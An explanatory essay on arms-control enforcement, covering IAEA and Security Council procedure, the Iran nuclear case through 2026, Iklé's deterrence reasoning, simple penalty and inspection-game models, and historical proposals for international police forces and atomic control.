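# How strong must sanctions be to enforce an arms-control limit against a capable violator?

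## What does enforcing an arms limit involve, and what would it mean for a sanction to match a weapon?

An arms limit is an agreed ban or ceiling on a weapon, or on an activity that leads to one, such as enriching uranium or training a large AI model. States have agreed to limits on nuclear tests, missiles, poison gas and germ weapons, among other things. No police force has authority over the states that sign these agreements, so what happens to a violator depends on what the other states are willing and able to do. A sanction is any penalty they impose for the breach, whether diplomatic, economic or military. An economic sanction applies only to trade or finance.

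The intuitive idea that the sanction behind a limit must be as strong as the weapon it restrains can mean several things. These meanings are easier to tell apart once we understand how enforcement works.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, makes a good running example because its procedures are old and well documented. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids every other party to acquire nuclear weapons. Those other parties must also accept safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

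### From suspicion to response

Enforcement starts with monitoring. In 2025, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi, in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Monitoring has to deter would-be violators and reassure states that comply that the others do too, according to Chayes (2006) in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*. In the Cold War, the two superpowers monitored each other, and even opened the roofs of their missile silos when a satellite passed over. Treaties with many members usually give the job to an outside body instead. One weakness of such bodies is that they often rent satellite time, so a violator who learns the schedule can stop work until the satellite has gone.

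The next step is to decide whether a breach has occurred. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, as set out in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the matter to the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The inspectors supply the evidence, but the Board's 35 member governments decide whether there was a breach, by a majority of those present and voting.

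The Board can find a state in non-compliance long before it reports the case to the Security Council, as it did with Iran. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (MyJoyOnline). The finding concerned years of failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at undeclared places, not a charge that Iran was building a bomb. Reporting the case to the Council took a second resolution, which the Board passed 454 days later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). The Statute obliges the Board to report a breach but sets no deadline. The Board had separated the two steps before, when it found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 (Arms Control Association) and reported the case to the Council the following February.

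Governments can also stall at this stage by disputing the evidence. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that many American allies had come to distrust Washington's claims about other states' weapons. He adds that some of them must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join punitive measures.

Then someone has to decide to act. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties matter to a state that depends on the agency's help, but much less to one with its own enrichment plants. For stronger penalties, the case goes to the Security Council, whose members may also have little will to act. Roberts observes that the other parties may never form a coalition to enforce a limit when the cheating does not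 endanger them, as in the 1990s, when Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

The last two stages are the action and its effect on the violator. The Council has no customs service or standing army, so its members must freeze accounts, search ships or send aircraft. Only the effect counts towards enforcement, and a long list of measures may have very little effect.

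Real cases do not always follow this order. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding and nearly 15 months before its referral to the Council, and the United States soon joined in. Neither acted on a Council decision. By the end of that month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. They have since worked at the Bushehr power plant, but Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when Western governments pressed the matter again at the Board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran's position is that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted. Enforcers who resort to force can therefore lose the monitoring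 with which enforcement begins.

### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement* calls the Council the NPT's "ultimate enforcement authority". The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

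On paper, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council go as far as war in response to a threat. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then use measures short of force under Article 41. The United Nations' *Chapter VII Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace* (2025) lists among them the interruption of economic relations, transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic ties. If the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 lets it authorise action by air, sea or land, including a blockade.

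The Security Council's voting rule can block enforcement. A decision needs nine votes, and on any matter of substance a "no" from one permanent member defeats it, though an abstention does not. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on action under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto action against itself or its friends. Governments have argued over this since 1946, when the United States proposed atomic controls with penalties that no veto could block.

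Two votes on Iran in the autumn of 2026 show that a veto can stop the UN Security Council from acting but not from discussing an issue. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), a draft resolution to renew the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran won 11 votes on 17 September, with two abstentions. It failed because Russia and China voted against it. On 27 October, the Council voted on whether to adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran. Anews reported the same tally, with Russia and China again opposed, but this motion passed because the veto does not apply to procedural matters.

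The rest of the UN cannot overrule a Security Council veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the vetoing states must explain themselves publicly in the debate, but the veto stands.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on enrichment, and it included a "snapback" mechanism to keep a veto from blocking their return. If a participant notified the Security Council of a significant breach, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). Without a resolution to continue it, the old sanctions returned automatically, so vetoing that resolution would help restore them.

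Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback of the UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief, and a United Nations account of the dispute records the Secretariat's view that the sanctions applied again from 27 September. Russia and China replied that the Europeans had no legal right to use the mechanism and that the sanctions had ended for good. They then vetoed the panel that would have reported on who was breaking the sanctions. The United States responded by proposing its own monitoring panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Snapback prevented a veto of the decision to reimpose sanctions, but it could not make two large trading powers carry out a decision they regarded as void.

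### Punishment, denial and time

Enforcers can try to deter a violation in two ways. In deterrence by punishment, they threaten to harm the violator afterward, for example by cutting off its export markets or destroying its army. In deterrence by denial, they try to convince a state that it would fail to build the weapon or gain nothing from having it. Export controls that keep centrifuge parts out of a country work by denial, while an oil embargo works mostly by punishment. A raid on an enrichment plant can do both, since it stops the work and destroys something expensive.

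Punishment depends heavily on credibility, which is how likely the violator thinks the enforcers are to carry out their threat. Credibility can be low even when the enforcers are very strong. An agency report in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* notes that observers saw Iran's 2026 referral as largely symbolic, since China and Russia could veto any sanctions that followed. The Security Council still had its full powers under Chapter VII, but few people expected it to use them. Military threats have a related difficulty. Chayes doubts that even the United States, then the world's sole superpower, could use force often, and she warns that threatening force may drive a state to build forbidden weapons in secret to protect itself.

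For denial, the critical quantity is breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a usable banned capability, counted from either the start of the violation or its discovery. If a secret programme takes 12 months and inspectors find it at the end of the ninth, breakout time is 12 months from the start but only three from discovery. A finding, a decision and an effective response must all fit into those three months, so a referral that takes 454 days is too slow. Punishment depends less on speed, because a penalty that arrives years late can still deter if the violator was sure from the outset that it would come.

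Iran's uranium shows how close to weapons grade a state can be before it starts a breakout. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, the ceiling in the 2015 deal, about 26 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each fissile atom. At 60 per cent fewer than one remains, and at weapons grade, roughly 90 per cent, about a ninth of one. So by 60 per cent, nearly all the uranium-238 has been removed. The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard if enriched further. Turning that material into a working bomb takes more time, so anyone estimating breakout time needs to specify whether they mean the time to produce the material or the weapon.

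### What makes a violator capable

A capable violator is a state that can build the banned weapon and can also resist, absorb or retaliate against the response. The idea goes back to the American strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in 1961 what should happen after a violation is detected. Roberts quotes his warning that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

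The oldest way to evade an arms limit is to hide the violation, as Chayes recalls Iraq doing with the IAEA's inspectors before 1991. A state can also leave legally, since Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it judges its supreme interests to be in danger. The Carnegie Endowment text raises the concern that states could approach the nuclear threshold as members and then leave. Finally, a violator can endure the penalties and carry on if it has a large economy or a government able to push the hardship onto its people.

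Retaliation affects the enforcers' decision because they must consider their own losses and perhaps those of their allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in September 2026 Iran responded to the destruction of five of its oil tankers by attacking American targets in Jordan. A nuclear-armed state could threaten far worse. Capability in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on who is enforcing the limit.

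### Three things "matching" can mean

The claim that a sanction must match the weapon can mean three things. Matching in kind means that enforcers must have the same class of weapon that the limit restrains, so that only a nuclear force could uphold a nuclear ban. Matching in effect means that the violator must expect a penalty at least as large as its expected gain, whatever means enforcers use to impose it. Timely denial means that enforcers must be able to stop the violation before the violator benefits from it, which depends on access, speed and breakout time, and may depend little on the size of the penalty.

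Suppose a state with no biological weapons learns that its neighbour has begun growing anthrax in a converted vaccine plant, hoping to win a border province by threatening to use it. The first state might persuade the neighbour's customers to stop buying its oil for ten years, a loss the neighbour considers much greater than the value of the province. If the neighbour expects this, the sanction matches the weapon in effect, even though the first state has no anthrax of its own and has not stopped any of the production.

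Or the enforcer might send saboteurs to wreck the fermenters before they yield anything usable. This denies the neighbour a weapon in time, but the penalty is only the loss of one plant, worth far less than the province it hoped to gain. Again, the enforcer needs no anthrax of its own.

Now suppose the first state has a large anthrax stockpile, but everyone knows its government would never release it. The neighbour vaccinates its soldiers and keeps producing anthrax. Both states have the same kind of weapon, but the neighbour expects no penalty and nobody has interrupted its work.

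## How large must a penalty be to deter a violation?

Around 1960, Western debate about disarmament focused mostly on how to catch states that cheated. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Iklé (1960) warned that detection alone may not deter violations. He argued that a violator must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

Iklé took the argument to a wider readership in January 1961, in *After Detection—What?*. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes him as director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at the time, but Congress created the agency later that year, and he did not become its director until 1973.

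### What a detected violator has to fear

Iklé's memorandum described the possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, for instance by tightening its alliances. It may also take restorative measures, such as building the missiles it had agreed to forgo, to return to the military position it would have had without the agreement. Or it may take punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

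World opinion sometimes moves governments, but embarrassment alone would probably not stop one that thought it needed a bomb to survive. In 1989 Japan gave up its right to opt out of an international ban on trading ivory, and the head of its Environment Agency said the aim was to avoid isolation. But *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions and that the other parties had threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto. Ivory also mattered little to Japan's security.

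A political reaction can do the violator more harm. Chayes and Chayes use the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. They argue that Washington would have met a Soviet defence with a limited response, perhaps a defence of its own, if there had been no treaty, but that building one in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship and endangered cooperation for a long time. If they are right, signing a treaty itself increases the penalty for doing what it forbids.

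Restorative measures are the easiest military response to justify, but they deter badly. Suppose a state secretly builds 50 missiles above an agreed ceiling. If nobody notices, it has a lead of 50. If its rival notices and builds 50 more, the two are level again, roughly where they would have been with no agreement. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator risks little, so it has good reason to try.

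To make a violator expect to lose by cheating, the injured country must do more than restore its position. Iklé saw that this would demand a "double sacrifice": the country gives up what it hoped to gain from the agreement and also carries a heavier military burden than if it had never signed. Its government would have to ask voters for more money just when they had lost the treaty that was supposed to save them money. If a violator doubts that a democracy will do this, it has reason to doubt the threat.

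### The violator's calculation

A small model helps illustrate how large a penalty must be. Its numbers do not describe any real state.

Let G be the gain from the violation, as the violator values it. Let d be the chance that others detect the violation, r the chance that they respond once they have detected it, and q the chance that their response takes the gain away. S is the penalty they impose on top. The violator faces a response with probability dr and loses its gain with probability drq, so it expects to keep (1 − drq)G and to pay drS. Violation pays when

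(1 − drq)G > drS.

Suppose a violation would gain the violator 100, with a 0.8 chance of detection and, if detected, a 0.5 chance of a response. The violator then faces a 40 per cent chance of a response. If the response removes the gain but adds no penalty (pure restoration), the violator still expects to gain 60, compared with nothing from compliance. To cancel that 60, enforcers need a penalty, S, of 150, because they would impose it only 40 per cent of the time. If their response cannot remove any of the gain, the violator expects the full 100, and S must be 250.

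The condition for deterrence can also be written as S ≥ G(1/dr − q), which shows that a response certain to remove the gain lowers the necessary penalty by G, here from 250 to 150. A penalty equal to the gain deters only if the response is certain, when the violator keeps what it gained, or at least 50 per cent likely, when the response always removes the gain. Because deterrence depends on expected values, the penalty that enforcers actually impose usually has to be a multiple of the gain.

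Suppose the violator can retaliate, perhaps by closing a shipping lane or firing on the enforcers' bases. If this cuts the chance of a response from 0.5 to 0.1, and the response would not remove the gain, the violator faces an 8 per cent chance of being penalised. S must then be 1,250 to deter a violation.

| Detection (d) | Response (r) | Response removes gain (q) | Penalty needed (S), for a gain of 100 |
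|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 250 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Better inspection does little to reduce the necessary penalty when enforcers are afraid to act. With r at 0.1, perfect detection only lowers the penalty from 1,250 to 1,000. Restoring r to 0.5 while leaving detection unchanged would lower it to 250. These figures illustrate Iklé's complaint about the debate of his day, that governments were working on d when r was the weaker term.

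The model treats S and r as independent, but in practice they probably are not. A heavier penalty usually harms the enforcers more, through lost trade or the risk of war, so they become less likely to impose it. Suppose they double their threat from 250 to 500, and this lowers the violator's estimate of r from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected penalty drops from 100, which was just enough to deter the violation, to 80, which is not. Enforcers may therefore do better to threaten a moderate penalty that does them little harm, because the violator is more likely to believe they will impose it.

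In the model, S is the loss as the government values it, so the penalty has to fall on whoever decides whether to violate the limit. Chayes observed in 2006 that the sanctions on Iraq punished the population, and asked whether they had changed Saddam Hussein's policies.

The probabilities are also the violator's own estimates. If inspectors would catch it 80 per cent of the time but it puts the chance at 40 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 250 to 500. Such optimism is a common problem, because governments with secret programmes have presumably convinced themselves that they can keep them secret.

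### When the weapon is ready before the response

The chance of a response probably changes as a violation proceeds. A state that would bomb a half-built plant may hesitate once the plant has produced a weapon that could destroy one of its cities. Suppose half of all detections come too late and enforcers never respond to them. If d is 0.8 and r is 0.5 for timely detections, the overall chance of a response falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and the penalty needed doubles from 250 to 500.

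If every detection comes too late, the expected penalty is zero however large S is, because S is multiplied by a zero chance of timely detection. No penalty deters a violator who is confident of finishing a warhead or a sufficiently powerful AI model before being detected, and of being untouchable afterwards.

Few violators could be that confident. A finished weapon makes invasion much more dangerous for the enforcers, but they can still refuse to buy the violator's oil. So r may fall close to zero for some responses and stay higher for others. Deterrence then depends on whether the remaining responses are large enough, and the weapon is likely to rule out the most severe ones.

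In 1977 Congress required "adequate verification" of arms agreements. Chayes and Chayes report that the Carter administration took this to mean that the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively. A mediocre detector that gives early warning may therefore be adequate, while even a perfect one is inadequate if it gives warning only after the weapon is ready.

### How far can a heavier penalty replace inspection?

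Inspections are expensive and host governments resent them, which is a reason to inspect less and punish more. Mathematicians have studied this trade-off since the early 1960s as "inspection games". In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define these as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. Both sides choose strategically, since the inspected party will cheat where it expects the inspector not to look.

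In the simplest version, the inspector visits with probability p and a visit always uncovers a violation. A violator who escapes gains G. One who is caught gains nothing and pays S. Cheating stops being attractive when

p ≥ G/(G + S).

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 150, the inspector must visit at least 40 per cent of the time to deter a violation, the same as the chance of a response in the earlier example. The required rate falls to 10 per cent with a penalty of 900 and to 1 per cent with a penalty of 9,900. Heavier penalties can therefore replace some inspections, but the required rate never reaches zero.

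Poor inspections limit how far more frequent visits can make up for a smaller penalty. If a visit uncovers a violation only half the time and the penalty is 150, the inspector must visit 80 per cent of the time to deter a violation. If the penalty is only 50, the required rate exceeds 100 per cent, so even constant inspection would fail to deter.

A larger penalty may not make the violator cheat less often. Suppose that the inspector and violator choose at the same moment, that an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 5, and that a missed violation lowers it by 100. If the inspector were sure of compliance, it would not inspect, and the violator would then cheat. In equilibrium, the violator cheats 5 per cent of the time, the rate at which the inspector's expected loss is the same whether or not it inspects. This rate does not depend on the penalty S, so raising S only lets the inspector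 inspect less often.

In the 1960s, the Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler proposed a solution in which the inspector announces its inspection rate beforehand and binds itself to it. If it commits to slightly more than 40 per cent in the example above, the other side does best by complying. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, regard this approach, known as leadership, as a natural fit for inspection. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, model a similar situation, in which the inspected state knows the safeguards procedures in advance, and conclude that it behaves legally under reasonable assumptions. The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector that finds nothing year after year will be under pressure to cut the inspection budget.

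Commitment does not help much when inspections run out. Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed an inspector with fewer inspections than the violator has opportunities. With one inspection for two opportunities, the violator can cheat safely at whichever one is not inspected. If G and S are both 100, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect the first opportunity with probability one third, and the violator can still expect a gain of 33. Raising the penalty to 800 cuts that gain to 10. No penalty, however large, would eliminate it, but a second inspection would.

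In all these games the penalty follows automatically once the inspector has found a violation, but in arms control that is not guaranteed. If governments respond to only half of the violations their inspectors find, the inspection rate in the example has to double from 40 to 80 per cent. If they respond to only one in ten, even constant and perfect inspection will not deter unless the penalty is at least 900. Avenhaus and Okada also allow for false alarms, which give governments a good reason to hesitate, especially when a wrongly accused state would face a severe penalty.

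### Do states comply because they fear penalties?

This arithmetic applies only if a government weighs gains against losses and cheats when the gains are larger. Chayes and Chayes think governments rarely behave this way. Officials lack the time to reassess every treaty, so ministries tend to follow the existing rule. The treaty probably reflects the state's interests anyway, since the state helped write it and signed voluntarily. Officials also generally feel obliged to keep legal commitments.

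They admit that nobody can prove this by counting. They ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider general compliance a more useful starting assumption than general cheating, and think it draws attention to the causes of most breaches.

One cause is ambiguity. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of the national territory but did not say how far from the border the periphery extended. Another is incapacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes saw the same danger in arms control after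 1991, when several Soviet successor states seemed to lack the money or expertise to destroy missiles as they were supposed to. A further cause is time, because large changes take years and a state checked partway through looks as if it is in breach.

Penalties don't help a state comply if it misread a clause or has no laboratory. For such cases, Chayes and Chayes recommend dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. If a government is cheating on purpose, they argue that other states should keep demanding explanations until it runs out of excuses and has to either comply or openly defy the agreement. They credit this pressure with the Soviet decision to dismantle an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk.

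They also accept that treaties can survive some cheating, much as most American police forces tolerate driving slightly above the speed limit. They describe a harsher response to nuclear proliferation. American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans for plutonium reprocessing in the 1970s, and the Security Council imposed drastic inspections on Iraq in 1991. They argue against coercion except in "egregious cases".

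In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually keep their treaties and that enforcement is rare. But they replied that compliance might be high because states choose to sign treaties that demand little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The school board could not judge the value of rehearsal by counting the mistakes.

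The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement offers little reward for cheating, so it needs little enforcement. Downs and colleagues expect deeper agreements to need stronger punishment, and they say the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain by cheating. The punishment need not resemble the offence or equal the harm to the victim.

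### Why deeper agreements need more

Suppose two states decide in each period whether to keep an agreement. While both comply, each receives R per period. A state that violates the agreement alone receives T in that period. Its partner then abandons the agreement for good, and the violator receives P in every later period. The discount factor δ is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, so a patient government has a δ close to 1.

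Permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T at once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A deeper agreement that raises the reward for compliance (R) to 4 and the temptation to cheat (T) to 9 has a threshold of 5/8, or 0.625. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the shallower agreement and break the deeper one, even though the deeper one is better for both sides while it lasts.

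The only punishment in this example is the end of the agreement, which is Iklé's restoration. It deters here because the violator loses the benefits of cooperation in every later period. Iklé's "tails we're even" describes a state that values the agreement no more than having none. For that state, R equals P and the threshold discount factor is 1, which no government that discounts the future can reach. To hold the government with a discount factor of 0.6 to the deeper agreement, its partner would have to lower P from 1 to about 0.67. The violator would then be worse off than if nobody had signed, so the measure would be punitive.

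Slow detection makes an agreement harder to sustain, because if cheating goes unnoticed for k periods, δᵏ replaces δ in the condition. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep the deeper agreement if its partner noticed cheating within two periods, since 0.8² is 0.64. If detection took three periods, the figure would fall to 0.51 and only the shallower agreement would hold.

Downs and colleagues model a similar problem with two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment to enforce it. Longer punishments support larger cuts, with diminishing returns. At a discount factor of 0.95, even permanently abandoning the treaty as punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. Larger cuts require a punishment worse than a return to the original tariffs.

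The model assumes that the injured state can make the violator worse off afterwards. If the violation produces a weapon that lets the violator dictate terms, P may be higher than R, in which case even a very patient government would cheat.

### The evidence on each side

Downs and colleagues find shallow agreements where their argument predicts them. Such agreements set ceilings that fit a state's own plans, so the state gains little by breaking them. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building and allowed more missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

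Antonia Chayes has since conceded part of this. In her 2006 essay, she wrote of the "shallow commitments" in the Cold War agreements, which the parties seldom violated. She added that both sides had so many weapons that a slight imbalance could not have threatened either, and that the weapons themselves deterred far more than verification did. In the model's terms, G was close to zero for a small violation. The same violation might matter a great deal if each side had only a few dozen warheads.

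The strongest counterexamples came at the end of the Cold War. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues say there is "no easy answer" to whether such treaties count against them. The Soviet Union was disappearing, so the cuts may have been closer than they seem to what its successor would have done anyway. Dai, another political scientist, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that expected punishment helped to uphold some American–Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement clauses, though their own conclusion about START is more tentative.

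This defence risks being circular, because a critic can always say that a treaty that holds without enforcement must have been shallow. Downs and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring depth against the position at signing or the trend before it, though they call such estimates crude. They also look at known violations, where states' tendency to choose easy treaties should distort the evidence less. They argue that ambiguity and incapacity cannot explain the oversized warships that several powers built under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s.

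Trade offers a cleaner test of the theory, because its rules deepened over decades. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. Governments evidently wanted stronger penalties before they gave up more protection. This is good evidence for the theory because it shows what negotiators believed they needed, but it is weaker evidence that the penalties themselves produced compliance.

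Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep oil and ballast water apart. Compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Chayes and Chayes attribute the improvement to a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The new rule raised both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and probably the chance of a response as well, since holding a ship in harbour costs the port state little. The case cannot show which change contributed most to the improvement, but it does show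 that enforcement is much easier when the violator has to come into the enforcer's harbour.

Downs and colleagues themselves think that new technology, shifting prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But they object that governments do not know how to produce such changes deliberately. The changes can also work against a limit. Downs and colleagues suggest that the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons was already weakening the nonproliferation regime.

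For arms limits on a capable violator, the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. A state that secretly builds a forbidden weapon has not misread a clause and does not lack technical help, so it is one of the egregious cases for which Chayes and Chayes accept coercion. Antonia Chayes later doubted that even well-targeted economic sanctions could deter leaders determined to have nuclear weapons. If those leaders believe their survival depends on the weapon, the most anyone can threaten to take from them is about equal to what they hope to gain. A penalty of that size deters them only if they are certain it will come, or if they think it at least 50 per cent likely and expect to lose the weapon as well if it does.

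## Why have some argued that enforcement must be no weaker than an aggressor's weapons?

Even when states know how large a penalty must be, it may be unclear who could impose it. Suppose every state has scrapped its nuclear weapons under a treaty, and one government then secretly builds ten. The other governments may agree that it deserves a penalty worth twice its gain. But they would have to use conventional forces and trade embargoes against the world's only nuclear power, and they might decide not to act.

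Between 1930 and 1946, several people who thought about this problem concluded that a limit needs a sanction as powerful as the weapon it restrains. They put the case in different ways, but the reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. A limit on a weapon disarms the states that obey it.
2. A state that breaks the limit therefore holds the strongest weapon.
3. Threats from states with weaker forces will not stop it.
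4. So the states that obey need a sanction at least as strong as the banned weapon.

Critics have attacked each of the three premises. They answer premise 1 by saying that a limit can leave the states that comply with some of the weapons, or with the means to make them quickly. They answer premise 2 by saying that a violator needs time to build the weapon, and that others can stop it before then. They answer premise 3 by saying that a different kind of weapon can deter the violator. Critics also argue that the conclusion is wrong even if all three premises are true, because a sanction that strong against a great power would be a war, and because whoever controls the sanction could become the next aggressor.

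### A police force with the best weapons

David Davies, a wealthy Welsh landowner (Lawry, 2022, *Solving the ‘Problem’ of the Twentieth Century*), published a book in 1930 on how to prevent war. According to Aberystwyth University's *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*, a summary of the book, Davies argued that states would keep fighting until they had another way to obtain justice. He thought this required them to disarm, which they would not do until they felt secure, and they would not feel secure until someone could enforce the law against an attacker.

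Davies thought modern science had made it possible to separate weapons by their purpose. A government needs only modest arms to keep order at home, because most citizens accept the law, and needs more powerful weapons only to fight other states. Under his "principle of differentiation", governments would keep the arms they needed for internal order and hand the more powerful ones to an international police force.

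Davies's proposal goes further than the argument that enforcement must be no weaker than an aggressor's weapons, since it would make the police force stronger than any state. He accepted that weak forces could not restrain a well-armed aggressor, so he wanted to prevent any aggressor from becoming well armed. A government that broke the limit would have to build its heavy weapons from nothing, while the police force would already have them.

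He expected the force to make aggression rarer, as judges and policemen make crime rarer, but didn't claim that it would abolish war. Governments would also lose the right to decide for themselves what counted as self-defence, and would have to justify their claims to an international authority. He supported the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, for want of anything better, but Aberystwyth University quotes his complaint that it gave "only a mild form of security".

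French governments had wanted something similar for years. In its review of the book, The Spectator (1930) traced the idea of pooled force to Léon Bourgeois, who pressed for it at the peace conference after the First World War. France made its most detailed proposal at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva on 5 February 1932. Under this plan, presented by the war minister, André Tardieu, only the League would own the heaviest bombers. States could keep battleships, large submarines and heavy guns only if they promised to make them available to the League. The League would also have a standing police force and control civil aviation, since airliners could be turned into bombers.

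Britain and the United States did not want to commit forces to such a body, and Germany demanded the same right to arms as other countries. In November France proposed a second plan, which would turn the armies of continental Europe into short-service militias and store their heavy weapons under League supervision. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and governments never adopted either plan.

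Tardieu's proposal had a weakness that Davies's did not. Much of the League's strength would have been ships and guns that belonged to the great powers. If one of those powers became the aggressor, the League would lose that country's ships and guns and have to fight against them.

### Warning time instead of a stronger weapon

The atomic bomb made the argument seem much more urgent. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from those that cheated. To prepare the American position, the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of control. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that no security system had any real hope without international enforcement, but they did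 not say who would punish a violator or how.

The consultants had left sanctions out on purpose. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that James Conant, a member of the committee supervising them, told them sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. The consultants expected a violation to lead to war, but they thought organising the war was a political question outside their competence.

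The plan by Barnard and colleagues relied on warning time. Most of the work of making a bomb was the same as that of producing atomic power, so an inspector would have to judge what a factory's owners intended. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They proposed instead that an international authority own the dangerous plants and the uranium mines, since every bomb required uranium. Any national uranium mine or separation plant would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would be a warning.

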